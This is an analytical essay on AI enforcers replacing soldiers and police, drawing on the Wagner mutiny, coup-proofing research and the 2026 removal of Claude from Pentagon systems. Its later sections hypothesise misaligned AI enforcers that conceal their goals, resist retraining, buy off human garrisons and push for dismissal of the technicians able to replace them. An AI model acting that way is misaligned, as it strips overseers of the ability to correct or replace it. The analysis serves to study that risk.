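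Komin (2023) writes in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?* that the armed forces did "next to nothing" to stop Wagner. The military analyst Gustav Gressel told DW that the convoy passed unopposed through Rostov and Voronezh, which both have important garrisons. According to Borogan and Soldatov, the defence ministry ordered only air units to attack the column, and they lost several helicopters and at least twelve pilots. The National Guard drove around the Rostov region, taking care to avoid Wagner. In Rostov, the FSB security service barricaded itself in its building, while in Moscow it called on Wagner's soldiers to arrest Prigozhin themselves.

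Analysts explain this in several ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggested that many officers secretly sympathised with Prigozhin, and described the armed forces as a collection of groups competing for posts and income. Borogan and Soldatov think the generals were afraid of misjudging Prigozhin's standing with Putin. Prigozhin might still have had influence, and a general who killed a friend of the president could expect trouble. The FSB and the National Guard were also poorly equipped to fight tanks, according to Control Risks' *Wagner mutiny exposes the fragility of political stability in Russia*.

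The equipment shortage cannot explain why the army sent no tanks, since it had plenty. Fear of backing the losing side fits better, because it also explains why almost nobody joined Prigozhin. Sympathisers who were sure he would win would presumably have joined him. As in Seoul in 2024, most people in the chain of command avoided committing themselves.

### Terms first, control later

That evening, with the column still short of the main ground defences around Moscow, President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus brokered a deal, and Prigozhin turned his men round. The government dropped the charges and let him leave for Belarus. Putin announced that Wagner would close but offered its fighters contracts with the defence ministry, as Vatican News (2023) reported. He received Prigozhin in Moscow five days after the mutiny, according to OCCRP's *Kremlin Confirms Putin's Meeting with Exiled Rebel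 Prigozhin*. On 23 August Prigozhin and other Wagner leaders died in a plane crash that many people suspect the Kremlin caused.

Putin had good reason to offer terms, because a battle outside Moscow would have pulled troops away from Ukraine and he had just seen how few of them were eager to fight the mutineers. Prigozhin had reason to accept, because he had somewhere between 8,000 and 25,000 men, had few allies, and depended on the people he was attacking for money and ammunition. Watling argues that the organisations were so intermingled that neither side could predict whom the soldiers would obey in a real fight.

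Once Wagner's column had stopped, delay helped Putin. He could break up the group by paying its men to work for somebody else, and his army could do without them.

Of the five conditions for overriding enforcers, the one Putin met least well was having people willing to obey him. He also did badly at noticing the danger, even though Western officials later said that the FSB had learned of the plot two days in advance. Kremlin officials had apparently dismissed Prigozhin's threats as a bluff, and Lukashenko admitted that he and Putin had "slept through" the warning signs. Putin had fewer problems with the other conditions. He could reach his generals and the public without going through Wagner, he had the larger army and the supplies, and Russia could survive without Wagner. Russia's ability to do without Wagner would have been much less certain if Prigozhin had marched in the winter, at the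 height of the fighting for Bakhmut.

Hardly anyone would fight for Putin during the Wagner mutiny, but he survived it because most of his enforcers did not join. Wagner was a small part of Russia's armed forces. A faction that had replaced every soldier and official with AI systems could not wait out a mutiny in this way, because the forces it needed to stay passive would be the same systems as the mutineers.

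An AI force might also be harder to win over with promises. Prigozhin gave up his best bargaining position in return for promises, and he died in a plane crash within two months. Whoever was responsible for the crash, an AI system that had read about it might hesitate to stand down in return for a promise that nobody would retrain it later.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to seize it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) opens with Machiavelli's warning about skilled mercenary captains, that "you cannot trust them because they always aspire to their own greatness". He added that unskilled captains will ruin you in the usual way.

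One response is to keep the army small. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (Besley and Robinson 2010), as summarised by McMahon and Slantchev, models a ruler who may be unable to credibly promise to pay a full-sized army enough to keep it loyal. In that case, the ruler settles for a weaker army and avoids a coup. McMahon and Slantchev object that if rulers did this reliably, there would be no coups to explain.

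Tunisia's rulers more or less followed this course, and *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) describes how it ended. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali relied on his police and kept the army small, badly equipped and out of politics. The army never overthrew him, but when protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, its chief of staff refused to help, and Ben Ali fled the country. Because he had kept the army marginal, its soldiers had little reason either to overthrow him or to defend him.

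Cuba in the 1930s shows the opposite danger, because its government could not keep order without the army. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave soldiers a larger role in rural schools. Congress impeached him at the request of the army's chief, Fulgencio Batista.

Neither the Tunisian nor the Cuban army had to fight for what it wanted. Svolik expects the most trouble between these extremes, where soldiers are useful enough to make demands and the ruler is strong enough to consider refusing. Each side then pushes to see whether the other will back down, and sometimes one pushes too far. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) supports this with data from many countries, finding that military intervention is most likely when the threat of mass opposition is moderate. If the same holds for automation, a faction might be in most danger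 from its soldiers when it is halfway through replacing them, because it would still need them for some tasks and they could see that it soon would not.

### Why a serious threat can keep an army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a general who seizes power also takes on the state's enemies. If those enemies are dangerous enough, he may prefer to let someone else rule.

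Their model gives the general a choice. Let *s* be his chance of defeating the outside enemy, *p* his chance of winning a coup, *b* what he gets from serving the present ruler, and *c* what a coup costs him. Ruling is worth 1 to him and defeat is worth nothing. Then

value of staying loyal = b × s

value of a coup = p × s − c

The chance of winning any fight depends on relative strength. If the army is four times as strong as the ruler's own guards, it wins a coup with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that serving is worth 0.5 to the general and attempting a coup subtracts 0.1. If the outside enemy is half as strong as the army, the general beats it two times in three. Loyalty is then worth about 0.33 and a coup about 0.43, so he rebels. If the enemy is three times as strong as the army, he beats it only one time in four. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a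 coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. He switches from rebellion to loyalty when the enemy is twice as strong as the army.

A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can therefore adjust the army's resources so that a coup is never worthwhile, though this may leave the army too weak to win. But if the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, the ruler may fund a large army because she wrongly believes the enemy is strong, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, can use that army against her.

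The outside enemy in this model could be an AI force that may turn on whoever is in charge. Officers would have more reason to stand by the faction if they believed in that danger than if they thought the AI harmless, so a human force might be most dangerous to the faction when the AI seemed most reliable. The officers would probably also be the ones inspecting the AI, and so would know more about it than the faction. If they found that it was safe, they might gain by hiding this so that the faction kept funding them.

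Unlike the enemy in the model, AI enforcers can take sides in a coup. Suppose loyal enforcers raise the strength of the faction's guards from 1 to 16. The army's chance of winning a coup falls from 80 per cent to 4/(4 + 16), or 20 per cent, and the general no longer has any reason to try. But if the machines disobey, the same formula gives the army only a 20 per cent chance of beating them. The weakness that deters the army from a coup therefore also leaves it unable to rescue the faction, at least in open battle.

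The army might also stand aside. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler. That describes Russia's garrisons in June 2023 fairly well. A misaligned AI could offer to let a human garrison keep its pay and barracks if it did not intervene.

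### What happens when rulers divide their forces

Rulers have usually tried to escape the dilemma by counterbalancing, and researchers have a fair amount of evidence about how well it works. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. By Quinlivan's count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, then none for the rest of the century. All three governments gave key posts to relatives or members of a trusted community, set several security agencies to watch the army and each other, and built a second army alongside the first.

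According to Quinlivan, the second army must be loyal, report to the ruler through channels outside the defence ministry, and be strong enough to fight rebels near key locations, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. In the late 1990s Iraq had eighteen regular army divisions, six Republican Guard divisions and some smaller elite units. Saudi Arabia stationed large units of its National Guard between the regular army and the capital.

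Quinlivan chose these three governments because they had survived, so they are a poor sample for judging the method. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on Middle Eastern and North African coups from 1950 to 2013, argues that such measures keep rulers in office longer but leave the risk of a coup high.

In *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), the political scientist Erica De Bruin describes how she used more than 2,200 sources to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years, then studied both failed and successful coups. She also studied sixteen coup attempts in detail in *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018).

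She found that counterbalancing makes a coup less likely to succeed. It seems to work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, because a new regime might disband their unit. It does much less to stop plotters from coordinating. But counterbalancing is not associated with fewer attempts, and creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

De Bruin's book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), breaks the results down by type of force. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, new militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard, but the army still overthrew him in 1966. De Bruin also found that a coup attempt is more likely to grow into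 a civil war when an armed counterweight exists.

According to the review, she could not rule out another explanation for the extra attempts. Rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create a new force, so the danger may lead to the force rather than the other way around. Probably both happen. Selim III's new regiments provoked the Janissaries, but he probably would not have created them if he had trusted the Janissaries.

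The AI force would be a new rival to the existing human army. De Bruin's result suggests that the army might be most likely to attempt a coup in the first year or so after the AI force arrives. A faction that expected this might dismiss its soldiers quickly, before it knew whether the AI force was reliable.

The Wagner mutiny only partly fits her findings. Russia had several armed bodies outside the army, and hardly any of them resisted. But Prigozhin wanted two men sacked and his contract renegotiated. He was not threatening to abolish the National Guard or the FSB, so their officers could expect to keep their jobs whether or not he succeeded. A human force kept as a check on AI would have a stronger motive to fight if it expected the machines to replace it.

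### When keeping a human force is worth the risk

A simple calculation can compare the two dangers. Let *h* be the yearly chance that the human force overthrows the faction, *a* the yearly chance that the AI stops obeying, and *r* the chance that the human force could then override it. If the faction dismisses the force, it loses power with probability *a* each year. If it keeps the force, it loses power with probability of roughly

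h + a × (1 − r)

Keeping the force is worthwhile if *a* is greater than *h*/*r*.

Past coups give a starting point for estimating *h*. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a widely used dataset. A later count gives 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, in more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). An average country therefore had about a 4 per cent chance of an attempt in any year, and a 2 per cent chance of a successful one. A faction that had just seized power would face a higher risk than the average country, though loyal machines would lower it. Nobody has measured *a* or *r*.

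The table shows how high the yearly chance of AI disobedience must be before keeping the human force pays. The values are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of a successful coup | Force overrides AI 20% of the time | 50% of the time | 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 5% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 10% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 4% | 20% | 8% | 5% |

Suppose a faction sees a 30 per cent chance of its AI disobeying in the next ten years, or about 3.5 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. With the average coup risk of 2 per cent and a force that would succeed half the time, the threshold for keeping soldiers is 4 per cent, so the faction should dismiss them, though only just. If it could halve the coup risk, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent and it should keep them.

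The calculation leaves out deterrence. A misaligned AI that expected to lose a fight might keep obeying, which would make the human force more valuable than the table suggests. But the AI might simply wait until the force had grown old or the faction had cut the force's budget.

### Why a frightened faction would choose differently

The formula treats losing power to a colonel and losing it to an AI as equally bad, but a faction's members may think losing it to a colonel is worse. A colonel who takes over will want them out of the way and may have them tried and executed, while an AI might leave them in the palace as figureheads. If a leader thinks becoming a figurehead is only a quarter as bad as being executed, the threshold in the last example rises from 4 to 16 per cent a year.

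The timing of the threats may also lead a leader to favour AI over human enforcers. He may expect his colonels to attempt a coup this winter and the AI to cause trouble in ten years, if ever. Suppose his existing rivals have a 20 per cent chance of removing him each year. He then has only about an 11 per cent chance of still being in office in ten years, so he can expect most of the later danger to fall on someone else.

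Leaders who took power by force know better than most what their own officers could do. Svolik quotes the political scientist John Waterbury on Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had used allies in the army to seize power and saw "no logical reason why others still in uniform could not do the same". No AI system has ever deposed a president, so leaders have no similar experience to make them fear one.

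None of this reduces the second danger. A misaligned AI might have no use for a figurehead after the first few years, and the leader is only guessing that it would treat him gently. He also leaves everyone else in the country out of his calculation. A coup might just give them a new ruler, or even improve their lives, but an AI force that nobody could override might be permanent.

### Smaller and weaker forces

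A faction might look for a human force that could stop the machines but could not take over. Under the formula, weakening the force helps only if it reduces the coup risk by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance of a successful override.

A human guard of a few thousand is cheap and easy to watch. Using data on coups between 1950 and 2017, Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found that plotters are less likely to capture a leader who has created a presidential guard, and that coups are more likely to succeed when plotters capture the leader. But a small force can also carry out a coup if everyone else stands aside, as ten soldiers did in Ghana in 1981. AI enforcers would not stand aside while they obeyed the leader, so the risk of a coup by the guard would be low. If the AI disobeyed, the guard might get the leader out of the building, but it could hardly retake the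 country.

Iraq and Russia both tried keeping a force without heavy weapons, with poor results. Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia, may have reached 650,000 men during the war with Iran in the 1980s. Quinlivan describes it as badly trained and short of supporting weapons, and says it frequently collapsed when the Iranians attacked. Russia's National Guard had little that could stop Wagner's armour in 2023. Within three days of the mutiny, its head, Viktor Zolotov, was asking for heavy weapons (Dimoski, 2023, *Putin*), and the Kremlin agreed. A faction might likewise have to arm its light force in the middle of a crisis, assuming it could still get weapons from the factories.

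One option is a force that only guards power stations, data centres, fuel and spare parts, and has the skills to shut the sites down. An army able to beat the machines could also beat the faction, but this force would need less strength, because cutting off a machine's electricity is much easier than governing a country. Rulers already use supplies to control their forces. Quinlivan notes that the Saudi air force commonly restricts fuel for training flights, which limits how far a disloyal pilot could get.

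Wagner's march shows how slowly cutting off supplies can work. The defence ministry controlled the shells and the money, but Prigozhin's men had stockpiled equipment and needed less than a day to get most of the way to Moscow. Supplies determined what happened to Wagner over the following weeks. Data centres running AI enforcers would stop as soon as the power failed, unless they had generators, but robots with charged batteries could still attack whoever cut the power. The people guarding the power supply would therefore need enough weapons to hold the site until the batteries ran down, which would bring back some of the coup risk.

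The next table puts invented numbers on these choices to show how the comparison works.

| Human force kept | Yearly chance of a successful coup | Chance of overriding the AI | Yearly AI risk at which it is worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full army | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Small force | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Force without heavy weapons | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Force holding supplies and sites | 0.5% | 25% | 2% |

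On these numbers, a small or lightly armed force is a worse choice than a full army, because it loses most of its usefulness along with its danger. The force that holds supplies and sites does best. Its advantage depends almost entirely on the 25 per cent in the third column. If the machines could store enough power to outlast a siege, or had taken over repairing the power stations, that figure might be closer to 5 per cent, and the threshold would rise to 10.

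The faction could divide the sites among several units so that no single one could blackmail it. De Bruin's findings suggest that each unit should have something to lose if another took over. But the faction would also need at least some of the units to act together against the machines. In June 2023, Putin's rival forces distrusted one another too much to join Prigozhin, but most were also too cautious to stop him.

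## Removing Claude from US military systems in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the US government to stop using Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, and gave the military six months to remove it. The military took a little over seven months. This is the best-documented case of a state removing an AI system its forces relied on, largely because Anthropic's lawsuits made public much of the correspondence between the company and the government.

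Claude sorted intelligence, wrote software and helped to plan operations, but people decided what to do with the results, so it was not an enforcer. The episode still gives some idea of how long an army needs to change its AI system in favourable conditions. The supplier and the government also depended on each other, and each complained of being coerced.

### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By the summer of 2025 Anthropic had a top-secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but had always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous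 lethal weapons.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, the company thought existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more of it than the user intended. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

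The Pentagon mainly argued that the military should decide how to fight within the law, without any supplier having a say. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic's two limits left a large grey area (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company or have Claude block one unexpectedly.

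Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also worried that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

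Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. If so, his objection is understandable, because a commander under fire does not want to wait for a company to take a call. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

### The order to remove it

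On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

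The District Court later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They make more sense as threats from a buyer that badly wanted Claude but disliked the terms.

Amodei refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon six months. He wrote, "We don't need it". Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

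Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon could not simply block Claude, because it was using the model in a war with Iran that had begun just after Trump's order.

### Seven months

Replacing the model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, which quotes a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks. Retraining people who rely on the old model takes much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, explained that users learn by trial and error which of a model's answers need a second look. When the model changes, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes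 different ones.

A Reuters report in Air Force Times said that Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets. The system contained instructions and automated sequences of tasks that engineers had built with Anthropic's coding tool.

Any replacement then needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. One contractor told Reuters that this could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The whole removal took about seven months, so his estimate was too high for most of the work. But Kahn had reason to expect delay, since she said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

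Many users did not want to give Claude up. Reuters found staff "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build their automated tasks, and others preparing to go back to it if the dispute ended. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Another official said people were obeying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

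This foot-dragging resembles that of the South Korean officers who delayed the president's troops in 2024, except that here people were protecting a machine. A faction that ordered its staff to disconnect an AI system might meet the same reluctance. Even loyal staff might stall if they thought the system was good and the order foolish, and the system's good record would help convince them.

By mid-March the Pentagon was installing other models, but its chief digital officer said it would need more than a month just to start moving off the tools in use over Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). It missed the deadline at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told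 reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, and the department confirmed it. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) noted two weeks later that nobody had explained why the removal was more than a month late.

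It is unclear when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) reports that the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude had been in active use for data analysis only a week before the announcement. The BBC's Spanish-language report, published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), describes the military's intelligence analysis with Claude as running through Maven.

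Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had switched the main system while some units kept their old tools. Michael was defending his own policy and had reason to make the change look smooth. The sources may have known only their own part of a very large organisation.

| What had to change | Time from the order, unless noted |
|---|---|
| The model on a classified network | minutes, once approved |
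| Access at the Treasury | about a week |
| Tools in use over Iran | over a month from mid-March before the move could start |
| Security approval for a replacement | months; one estimate was 12 to 18 |
| About 90 per cent of classified systems | 6½ months |
| All use of Anthropic's products | just over 7 months |
| Users' knowledge of the new model's mistakes | unknown |

Accounts differ on how well the replacements work. A contractor told Reuters in March that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubted in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military had found an adequate substitute for Claude or had fully stopped depending on it. However, the reports they cite on the military's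 difficulties in removing Claude date from March.

Michael admitted that relying solely on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because any model can fall behind its competitors. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, by contrast, told the Associated Press it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

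### Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off

Two courts considered how much power Anthropic had over a model the military was already using. On 27 August the District Court in California set aside Hegseth's designation under one law and found that he and Trump had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that the government had by then backed away from its claim of a "backdoor". Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not read the military's requests, alter the model or shut it down, and its two limits existed only in the contract.

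On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. That law defines risk more broadly, and the majority held that it covers a supplier who restricts how a product works, whatever the supplier's motives. The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for sabotage and deception and did not cover a company that openly enforced its contract terms.

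The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no "kill switch". But Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to the opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny. The judges also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing.

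The two courts' views of Anthropic's leverage applied to different periods. In the short term, Anthropic had almost no power over the copy the military already held, which would have kept working. It had considerable power over the military's access to better versions, and that power would have grown as the old copy became outdated. In April, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude, news reports cited by the District Court indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new and more capable model, Mythos.

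### Why an AI police force would be harder to remove

Anthropic set the terms, and Claude had no part in the dispute. The company stated its limits openly, so nobody had to discover a hidden refusal. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it wanted to, which a misaligned AI would have no reason to do.

Claude also could not have used force to prevent its removal. Kahn told Scientific American that the military used it much like a chatbot, on top of existing software, and had not connected it to anything that could fire a weapon. Technicians could delete it without asking anyone's permission. If an AI system had controlled the server room doors and the robots outside, someone might have been able to replace the model in minutes, but only if they could get in.

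OpenAI, Google and xAI were also ready to take over. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Trump's order. The military also still had its staff. After Claude's removal, some officials searched large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, which they found slow and wasteful, according to Air Force Times. A faction that had dismissed its officials would have no staff to do this work by hand.

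Seven months is therefore probably a low estimate of how long a state would need to replace an AI system that its police and army depended on. The war the Pentagon was fighting at the time may have slowed the work, and practice or better planning could shorten it. But a faction whose AI enforcers had stopped obeying could not rely on them to keep working normally while it replaced them.

### How dependence changes a bargain

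Hegseth complained that Anthropic was holding soldiers "hostage". He feared hold-up, which usually happens when one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other party then demands better terms.

The classic treatment is *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher at an agreed rent of $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and cost the equivalent of $4,000 a day to build, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the building cost is already spent, and moving the press elsewhere would earn the printer only $1,000 a day after running costs. The publisher can therefore cut the rent almost to $2,500, and the printer will still do better by staying.

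Having invested, the printer could lose the $3,000 difference between those two rents. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can push the rent down only to that level, so the printer has $2,000 at risk. This competition protects him even if he never deals with the second publisher.

Klein and his co-authors applied this to General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body. They argued that Fisher exploited the contract until General Motors bought the firm outright in 1926. Ronald Coase, who founded the economic study of why firms exist, later examined the records and denied that any hold-up took place. The logic does not depend on that example, but the dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish who exploited whom.

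Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), described how a buyer gets into this position through what he called the "fundamental transformation". At first, many suppliers compete for the contract. Then the winner and the buyer adapt to each other, so the losing bidders are no longer on equal terms when the contract comes up for renewal. The Pentagon could have chosen among several models in 2024. By 2026, its users had learned Claude's quirks, and its targeting software included Claude's work.

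Contracts cannot fully prevent this, because nobody can anticipate everything that might happen. Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), showed why ownership of the equipment then matters. In one of their examples, a chef can prepare, at a cost of 100, to give a tycoon a meal at sea worth 240. If the yacht's skipper owns the yacht, the chef must split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef's share is 80, less than the cost, so the chef does not prepare. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the tycoon and chef can hire another skipper, and the chef gets 120, which covers the cost.

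Hart and Moore define an asset's owner as someone who can exclude others from it. In business, a court can enforce that exclusion, for example by ordering people off a yacht. If a faction's AI enforcers guard the building that houses their servers and also serve as the police, they decide who gets in. For the purposes of the bargain, they then own the servers, even if the faction holds legal title to every one.

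It is harder to say which side held up the other in 2026. As the military grew more dependent, Anthropic kept two limits it had always had, gave up others, and did not raise its demands. The Pentagon asked for the new clause and threatened Anthropic with a label that, the company says, cost it billions of dollars in business. But Michael's worry about future versions was about hold-up, and a buyer can reasonably act on that worry before any hold-up happens.

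### A worked example

A simple model shows how much a faction's position depends on what it could do without its enforcers. Suppose the enforcers' work is worth 100 to the faction, and the two sides bargain over how to divide that. Each must get at least its outside option, and they split whatever is left equally. If the faction's outside option is *F* and the enforcers' is 0, then

enforcers' share = (100 − F) / 2

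faction's share = F + (100 − F) / 2

Suppose the faction has kept enough soldiers and officials to get by without its AI enforcers, and this fallback is worth 40. An agreement adds 60, which the two sides split evenly, so the enforcers get 30 and the faction ends with 70. If the faction has no fallback but would come to no harm without an agreement, its outside option is worth 0 and each side gets 50.

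If losing its enforcers would ruin the faction, its outside option is far below zero. Suppose it is minus 200. An agreement is then worth 300 more than a breakdown, and the enforcers take half of that, or 150, which leaves the faction at minus 50. The faction concedes more than the enforcers' work is worth to keep them from leaving, because minus 50 is still much better than minus 200.

| Faction's position | Faction's outside option | Enforcers' outside option | Enforcers get | Faction gets |
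|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working human reserve | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| No reserve, no harm from a breakdown | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Breakdown means ruin | −200 | 0 | 150 | −50 |
| Breakdown ruins both sides | −200 | −200 | 50 | 50 |

In the last row, the faction can destroy its enforcers if they refuse to work, which in theory restores an equal split. But the enforcers might doubt that the faction would destroy them, since that would ruin the faction too.

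The table also shows how much a human reserve is worth to the faction, even if the reserve never fights. In the third row, dismissing the reserve takes the faction from 70 to minus 50, a loss of 120. If there is only a one in ten chance that its AI enforcers would ever bargain, the expected loss is 12, so the faction should be willing to give up as much as 12 to keep the reserve. A ministry looking for savings will see the cost of the reserve in its accounts every year, but not the expected loss that the reserve prevents.

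Splitting the gain equally is an assumption that game theorists have good reasons to question. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, 1986) models two sides who take turns making offers. A poor alternative elsewhere may not weaken a party in these talks, because nobody believes the party would leave the talks for it. The split depends instead on how each side fares while the talks continue. A faction whose only alternative is exile abroad might therefore still get half, provided that its police kept working during the talks. If they stopped, the faction might not survive the week, and minus 200 would fairly describe its position.

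### Whether an AI enforcer could bargain

The example assumes the AI enforcers have interests, but they may not. To extract concessions, they would need their own goals, a credible threat to withhold their work, and no rival that could replace them.

A refusal alone does not show that an AI has such goals. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because it was not the version made for government. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the District Court. Nothing suggests that the model was pursuing goals of its own. A refusal of that kind does not change with how much the user depends on the system, whereas an enforcer engaged in hold-up demands more as its employer's alternatives get worse.

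Even if the AI has no goals of its own, the people who control it can bargain. A faction that bought its enforcers from a company might end up negotiating with the company's engineers over the next version. That would be close to the Pentagon's situation, and to the one Wagner exploited when it threatened to leave Bakhmut during the battle.

A misaligned AI has its own goals, but threatening the faction would be risky while the faction could still replace it. The threat would reveal the misalignment, and the faction could then retrain the AI or switch to another. So early obedience and an early lack of demands would both be weak evidence that the AI was harmless.

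AI enforcers might gain concessions that nobody negotiated or even proposed. A leader who suspects that they would resist an inspection may stop asking for one, and may tell himself that he trusts them. The caliphs' Turkish commanders needed a human ruler, but an AI that did not need one would not have to bargain at all.

A rival system would weaken the AI's position most directly, as OpenAI's models weakened Anthropic's. That rivalry was useful to the Pentagon because the rival came from a different company, human technicians could install it, and the old system could not stop them. Rivals also need time to prepare. The Pentagon had a good long-run alternative to Claude, but in March 2026 it was at war and the replacement was still awaiting approval.

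An AI enforcer that did bargain might ask for more computing power, or a promise that nobody would retrain it. The most damaging request would be one that reduced the faction's alternatives. For example, the AI might ask the faction to dismiss the last forty technicians who knew how to install a different model, on the grounds that they were a security risk. Dismissing them would save money and might well remove a potential traitor, with little immediate harm to the faction. But on the figures in the table, it could move the faction from the first row to the third.

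## Automation of fighting in Ukraine and the path from partial to total replacement

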